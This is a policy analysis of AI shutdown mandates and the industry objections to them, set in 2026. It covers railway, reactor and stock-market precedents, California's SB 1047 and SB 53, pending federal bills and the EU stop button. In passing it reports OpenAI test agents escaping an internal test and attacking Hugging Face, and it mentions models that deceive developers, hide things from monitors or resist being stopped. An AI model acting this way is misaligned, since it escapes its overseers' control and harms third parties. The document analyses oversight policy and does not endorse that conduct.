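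Chinese developers have come close to the leading American ones, with open-weight models only months behind. No American shutdown mandate was in force during that time, so other causes must explain the narrow gap. A mandate could still narrow it further. If it delayed every American release by a month, it would cut a four-month lead to three. A duty to keep an off switch need not delay releases, because a company can build the switch while it trains the model. A shutdown order is more likely to take a model off the market for a time, as when Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but the developer can continue its research during the shutdown.

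### What happened on railways, in reactors and on stock markets?

Lawmakers have required stopping mechanisms in other industries. In 1893 Congress ordered railways that crossed state lines to fit continuous brakes, which let the driver slow the whole train from the engine. Until then, crews on many freight trains had to climb along the roofs and turn a brake wheel on each car. George Westinghouse had patented an air brake in 1869, and passenger trains commonly used one, but many railways had put off the expense of refitting their freight cars. After the law passed, railways asked for more time, and regulators moved the deadline from 1898 to 1900.

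The railways were right that refitting would be slow and expensive, but freight traffic still rose strongly over the following decade. Better brakes probably helped, because a driver who can stop a heavy train can safely run it faster, but the wider economy was growing too. The law also solved a problem that no railway could solve alone. Railways exchanged freight cars, so one company's brakes were of limited use on a train full of another company's unbraked cars. Stopping an AI agent requires similar cooperation among the developer, the deployer and the owners of the servers.

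The comparison is flawed because Congress mandated a train brake that engineers had been improving for more than twenty years, while companies are still working out how to stop groups of AI agents. Unlike a train, an AI system could also learn to avoid being stopped.

The nuclear industry never seriously disputed the need for a shutdown system. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, had emergency control rods. Companies did dispute how much backup regulators should demand, and during the 1970s they maintained that automatic shutdown was so reliable that extra protection against its failure wasn't worth the cost. In February 1983 the automatic shutdown at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days, and operators had to stop the reactor by hand. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required the extra protection the following year.

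American orders for new reactors had collapsed by then. High interest rates, weak growth in electricity demand and a much wider set of safety rules all contributed, so the collapse is weak evidence about the effect of shutdown systems alone. It does give some support to trade groups' broader fear that a series of rules can do damage that no single rule would.

A reactor is easier to stop than an agent in one respect, because engineers know where the reaction is happening. But stopping it does not end the danger. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel melted after the tsunami knocked out the cooling. Agents can likewise leave harmful programs running after the model has stopped.

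Stock exchanges are the closest parallel to a shutdown order. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which pause all trading when prices fall by a set amount. Critics predicted that traders would rush to sell before a pause and deepen the fall. In March 2020 the breakers halted American trading four times, for 15 minutes each, and the markets reopened each time. Between 1987 and 2020, trading and the number of new financial products grew enormously.

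China's experience supports the critics. In January 2016 it introduced stock market circuit breakers that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Because the two limits were so close, traders had a strong reason to sell quickly after the first pause. The breakers closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended them. A badly designed shutdown mechanism can therefore cause the harm its opponents predict, even where a better design works.

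American stock market circuit breakers have a published numerical trigger, affect every trader at once and usually have a known restart time. H.R. 9917 sets numbers for only one of its four kinds of covered incident, the one based on deaths and economic damage. A shutdown order would apply to one company while its competitors kept selling, and nobody could say in advance when it would end. Investors can plan for a 15-minute trading pause much more easily than for such an order.

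### Could a reliable stop speed adoption?

People may be more willing to use a powerful AI system if they know they can stop it, so a shutdown mandate could increase the market for AI, especially for agents that handle money, passwords or customer records. Bhargava told TechTarget that companies are already asking AI vendors for contract terms similar to a kill switch, though no law requires them yet. These companies worry about vendors that turn on AI features without their knowledge, and about software running on servers they can't simply shut off themselves.

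Vendors have begun to sell what these buyers want. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Salesforce is also a member of BSA, so one of the trade groups in this debate represents a company that profits from stop controls.

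This shows that some customers value the ability to stop an agent, but not how much more AI they buy because of it. Neither TechTarget nor Axios gives figures for contracts, sales or adoption, and a lawyer who advises on AI risk is likely to meet the most cautious customers. A better test would compare how quickly similar companies adopt agents with and without shutdown controls.

The evidence that shutdown mandates slow innovation is no stronger. In the US Chamber's survey, one-third of small-business owners said they would use less AI if they had to comply with laws like Colorado's and California's, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. The owners were predicting how they would respond to an imagined cost, and those laws do not require a shutdown capability.

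Customers probably care more about who controls the switch than whether one exists. A bank has less to fear from using an agent it can stop itself, but it has a new reason to hesitate if the developer or the government can stop the agent without asking. Ofonagoro notes that the federal bill raises such concerns about continuity for business customers. MuleSoft's product gives control to the customer, whereas H.R. 9917 would give it to the model's operator and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The commercial demand for stop controls is therefore weak evidence that the bill would speed adoption.

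The market may also supply these controls without a law, as opponents of a mandate would expect. Large customers can insist on them, but a small firm that accepts a vendor's standard contract can't. Contracts protect only the people who sign them, and Hugging Face had no contract that could have stopped OpenAI's test agents from attacking it.

Another reason for a common rule is that without one, a cautious company may lose ground to its rivals, as O'Brien and colleagues warned. A duty on every large developer would put companies that spend money on stop controls at less of a disadvantage. It would not protect a company that chose to stop its model while competitors kept theirs running, and foreign or smaller developers outside the law could still undercut those covered by it. Congress could encourage adoption more directly by requiring developers to give business customers a stop control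 for the agents acting on their behalf, which H.R. 9917 does not require.

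## How far have the objections shaped the law?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as the trade groups had asked. It is harder to establish that he did so because they asked, since documents seldom show whether a lobbyist's letter persuaded an official or the official already agreed with it.

### The veto of SB 1047

On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other organisations, including CCIA, TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association, asked Newsom to veto the bill. The first paragraph of their letter lists "kill switches and full shutdown mandates" among the bill's faults. The letter mentions the subject only once more, in a passage that says the kill switch and the customer checks required of cloud companies would violate customers' privacy. That objection fits the checks, which required cloud companies to collect personal data,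 but not the kill switch, which collects no data.

The letter also told Newsom that amendments had made only marginal changes to the bill. This was wrong about the shutdown duty, which legislators had by then narrowed to models that companies "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted the objection that size is a poor measure of risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. He also accepted the argument for regulating uses, complaining that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He worried about curtailing innovation too. The coalition had suggested building on the work of the federal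 AI Safety Institute, and Newsom cited it as a source of better evidence.

Newsom rejected two of the coalition's other arguments. Its letter said the threats "in no way appear to be imminent" and called for federal solutions. Newsom disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

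Newsom's veto message does not mention shutdown, open-weight models, liability for other people's misuse or the customer checks. He objected to how the bill chose which models to cover, and his veto blocked the shutdown requirement along with the rest of the bill. The veto is therefore weak evidence of his judgement on shutdown requirements themselves.

The trade groups may not have persuaded Newsom, because he was worried about innovation before they wrote to him. Their own letter quotes a speech he had made at Berkeley earlier that year, warning that over-regulation could put California "in a perilous position". Later in September he told an audience at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. Salesforce belongs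 to BSA, but Newsom's remarks at its conference do not show whether the trade groups changed his mind.

Several Democratic members of the US House made the same case against the bill, as did Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that when Newsom announced the veto, he said he was working with Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist whose criticism of the bill CalChamber had publicised. The trade groups' letter and Newsom's veto message overlap enough that the letter probably had some influence, but nothing published shows that it was decisive.

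### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, used its recommendations for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and summarises its provisions in 34 points, none of which requires a shutdown capability.

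SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, its requirement for a written safety document, its whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duties on cloud companies and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Large developers must instead report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

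Newsom had objected to regulating models by size, yet he signed SB 53, which does so. Like SB 1047, it doesn't cover small biology models. The trade groups' argument about thresholds helped defeat SB 1047 but had almost no effect on how SB 53 determines which models are covered. The bills differ instead in how much they require of the companies they cover.

The committee's analysis is the clearest evidence of industry influence in California, because it lists thirteen changes that legislators made to SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". These are some of the larger ones:

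| | Earlier version of SB 53 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Developers had to disclose them publicly | Developers send the state confidential summaries |

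The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

Wiener left a shutdown duty out of SB 53 from the start, so it is not on the list of concessions. He probably saw little point in reviving a part of SB 1047 that industry disliked. If so, the trade groups got rid of the duty without Newsom ever endorsing their case against it.

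One concession does affect shutdown indirectly, by limiting which incidents officials hear about and can therefore press a company to stop. Legislators narrowed some kinds of "critical safety incident" to those that cause harm, so losing control of a model now counts as one kind only if somebody dies or is injured. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its monitoring, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California could easily have received no report of an escape like the Hugging Face one.

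SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to comply with its own description. A developer that included a shutdown procedure would have to follow it, but the law does not require developers to include one.

New York's RAISE Act has no shutdown duty either, and neither did the version that the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final law was less strict than the bill that four of the trade groups had opposed in May 2025, but their opposition did not remove a shutdown duty, because the bill never contained one. By 2025, the sponsors of the country's two main frontier AI laws were no longer seeking such a duty.

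### The Senate exchange of 16 September 2026

Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. Rand Paul's objection stopped it. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

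Kennedy wanted people to be able to shut down a system that became uncontrollable. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model helps build a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. He chose a narrow bill partly for tactical reasons. On the morning of the request, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported his view that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the November midterms, and probably in the weeks after them as well.

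Paul objected to the bill's reach, citing prescription software as an example. He also said that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it, and warned that haste could kill innovation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay, The Express Tribune reports. The next day Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", and said senators should first hear from people who work in it.

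Paul makes the same arguments as the trade groups about breadth, uncertainty and innovation, but he seems more likely to agree with them than to have been influenced by them. He has opposed federal regulation of many industries throughout his career, and none of the reports connects his objection to a trade group.

The bill left the switch with the companies, which met one of the main objections to shutdown powers, but it still failed. The outcome does not show how a majority would have voted, because a single senator can block unanimous consent. Kennedy was also pessimistic about support from other senators. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say," he said in Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

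### What is before Congress in December 2026

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in committee in late November. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the Kill Switch Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce it.

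According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three newer proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. But its July version, which Trahan has since revised, included an emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could also issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination. Internal use matters here because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, which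 H.R. 9917 might not cover.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Refusing approval would keep a model off the market, which is different from stopping one already in use.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost at once.

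| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Must companies be able to stop a system? | Who in government could stop or block one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Yes | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Paul blocked fast-track passage | Yes | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised, no vote yet | No separate duty reported | The Commerce Department |
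| MONITOR Act | New in the Senate | No separate duty reported | The Commerce Department, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | No separate duty reported | The Secretary of Commerce |

In 2024, SB 1047 would have required companies to have a shutdown capability but given no official the power to order a shutdown. The newest federal bills emphasize the power to order a shutdown over the requirement to have the capability. This is an odd result if the objections were shaping the law, because critics have found that government power more alarming than a company's duty to keep an off switch. It also leaves a practical gap, because an emergency order under the SAFE AI Act would depend on whatever controls the company already had. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last reported copy of the models behind the July attack.

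Incidents seem to have influenced legislators more than arguments did. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) notes that H.R. 9917 came days after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" when presenting the SAFE AI Act.

The objections have still affected how sponsors talk about their bills. Kennedy said he wanted to balance innovation against public safety. Supporters of H.R. 9917 go further and argue that the bill would help innovation. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, says in the announcement from Rep. Lieu's office.

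Senators were also negotiating less publicly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, as CCIA and other trade groups want. None of the three newer bills would override stronger state laws. One of Reuters' sources was a lobbyist involved in the Senate talks, so industry was taking part, though the report does not say whom the lobbyist represented or what they obtained.

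That leaves California free to try again. On 7 December its legislators introduced a package of bills that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on self-improving systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented SB 27 alongside its author, Senator Josh Becker. The bill would limit the computing power that developers can devote to AI research and development. Mowshowitz supports the bill in *RTFB* (2026) but thinks it would have been far outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier. Newsom leaves office in January, so a different governor will decide whether any of the bills becomes law.

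### Did industry delay the European stop button?

The European Commission included the stop button requirement in its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The requirement remained after three years of negotiation, so any lobbying by companies to remove it failed. The final text added that the system must come to a halt "in a safe state".

Industry objectors had more success with the timing. The duties on high-risk systems, including the stop button, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2025 CCIA's European office asked the EU to "stop the clock", and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one. It would move the duties back to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment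 and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Legislators changed the timetable in 2026.

The Commission attributed the delay to late technical standards. European standards bodies had indeed missed their deadline, and companies would have had to prove that their oversight measures were adequate with no agreed definition of "adequate". Several governments also wanted more time. Industry pressure probably contributed to the delay, but it was not the only cause, and the late standards might have forced a postponement anyway. None of the public campaigning was mainly about the stop button. That requirement was delayed because it belongs to the same group of duties as record-keeping and data quality, and the proposal did not change its wording.

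### Companies and their trade groups

Companies that train frontier models have not always agreed with industry associations, and they disagreed with one another about SB 1047.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Kwon argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would slow progress and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He did not object to the bill's shutdown duty, and Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision.

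In July, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators removed, among other things, penalties for companies that had not yet caused harm. Wiener accepted several of its proposals in August and said so publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Wiener's acceptance of the proposals is better evidence of influence on the bill than anything the trade groups can show. It also directly affected the shutdown duty, since the final text did not let the state fine a developer merely for lacking an off switch.

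At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made a promise that sounded stricter than SB 1047. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. News reports called this a "kill switch", which was misleading, because the promise covers the decision to go ahead with a model and includes little about how to stop one that is running. It was also voluntary, and the companies would set the thresholds themselves. Google, Meta and OpenAI could sign it and oppose SB 1047 without contradicting themselves, because they could revise a promise they had written, which they could not do with a statute.

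Anthropic broke with the trade groups more clearly in 2025, when it supported SB 53 while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were still demanding amendments. In June 2026, while two of its own models were offline, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. By October it was privately offering Congress a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the draft, which an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed was a version of proposals the company had promoted since June.

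Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* concludes that Commerce would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model.

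Anthropic's draft would let officials act on a risk before anything had happened, which H.R. 9917 would not, but its trigger is otherwise much harder to meet. H.R. 9917 would allow an order when a system hid something from its monitors, even if no one was harmed. Anthropic's draft would probably not have allowed one against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, unless officials could show that a billion dollars or fifty lives were at stake. It almost certainly would not have allowed the June directive against Anthropic's own models. The company has accepted the principle of a shutdown order, but under its proposed terms it would rarely receive one. Its draft would also override some state laws, a position it shares with the trade groups.

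By the autumn of 2026, laboratory leaders were discussing more than emergency measures. Anadolu carried a report that one of Anthropic's co-founders thought an emergency shutdown button could become mandatory. According to the Associated Press, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. In early December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", as Hashim and colleagues report. A leader may favour a slowdown that binds competitors equally but still oppose letting an official order one company to switch something off. Even so, CalChamber's 2024 coalition seems very unlikely to have signed any of these statements.

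### What the trade groups have said since

The trade groups have said little about shutdown in 2026. None of the eight appears to have published a response to the emergency powers in the FRONTIER, MONITOR or SAFE bills, or to have taken a position on H.R. 9917 or Kennedy's bill. Their silence on the MONITOR Act means little, since the bill was only days old in early December, but H.R. 9917 had by then been public for more than four months.

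When industry groups discuss frontier models, they concentrate on duties other than shutdown. NetChoice (2026) testified in May against Illinois SB 315, a frontier-model bill that would require annual outside audits from 2028. It argued that there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for such work, that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to do the impossible, and that "unreasonable catastrophic risk" has no clear meaning, asking, "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable?" It also predicted, as CalChamber had in 2024, that investment and researchers would go elsewhere, but it did not object to an off switch.

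The groups may have stayed silent because they think H.R. 9917 is unlikely to pass and not worth a letter. They may be dealing with it privately, as Anthropic did with its draft, or their members may disagree, which is plausible for an association like BSA that represents both OpenAI and Salesforce. Campaigning against off switches would also be awkward in the months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Their silence doesn't mean they accept the bill, and they would probably speak up if it reached the House floor.
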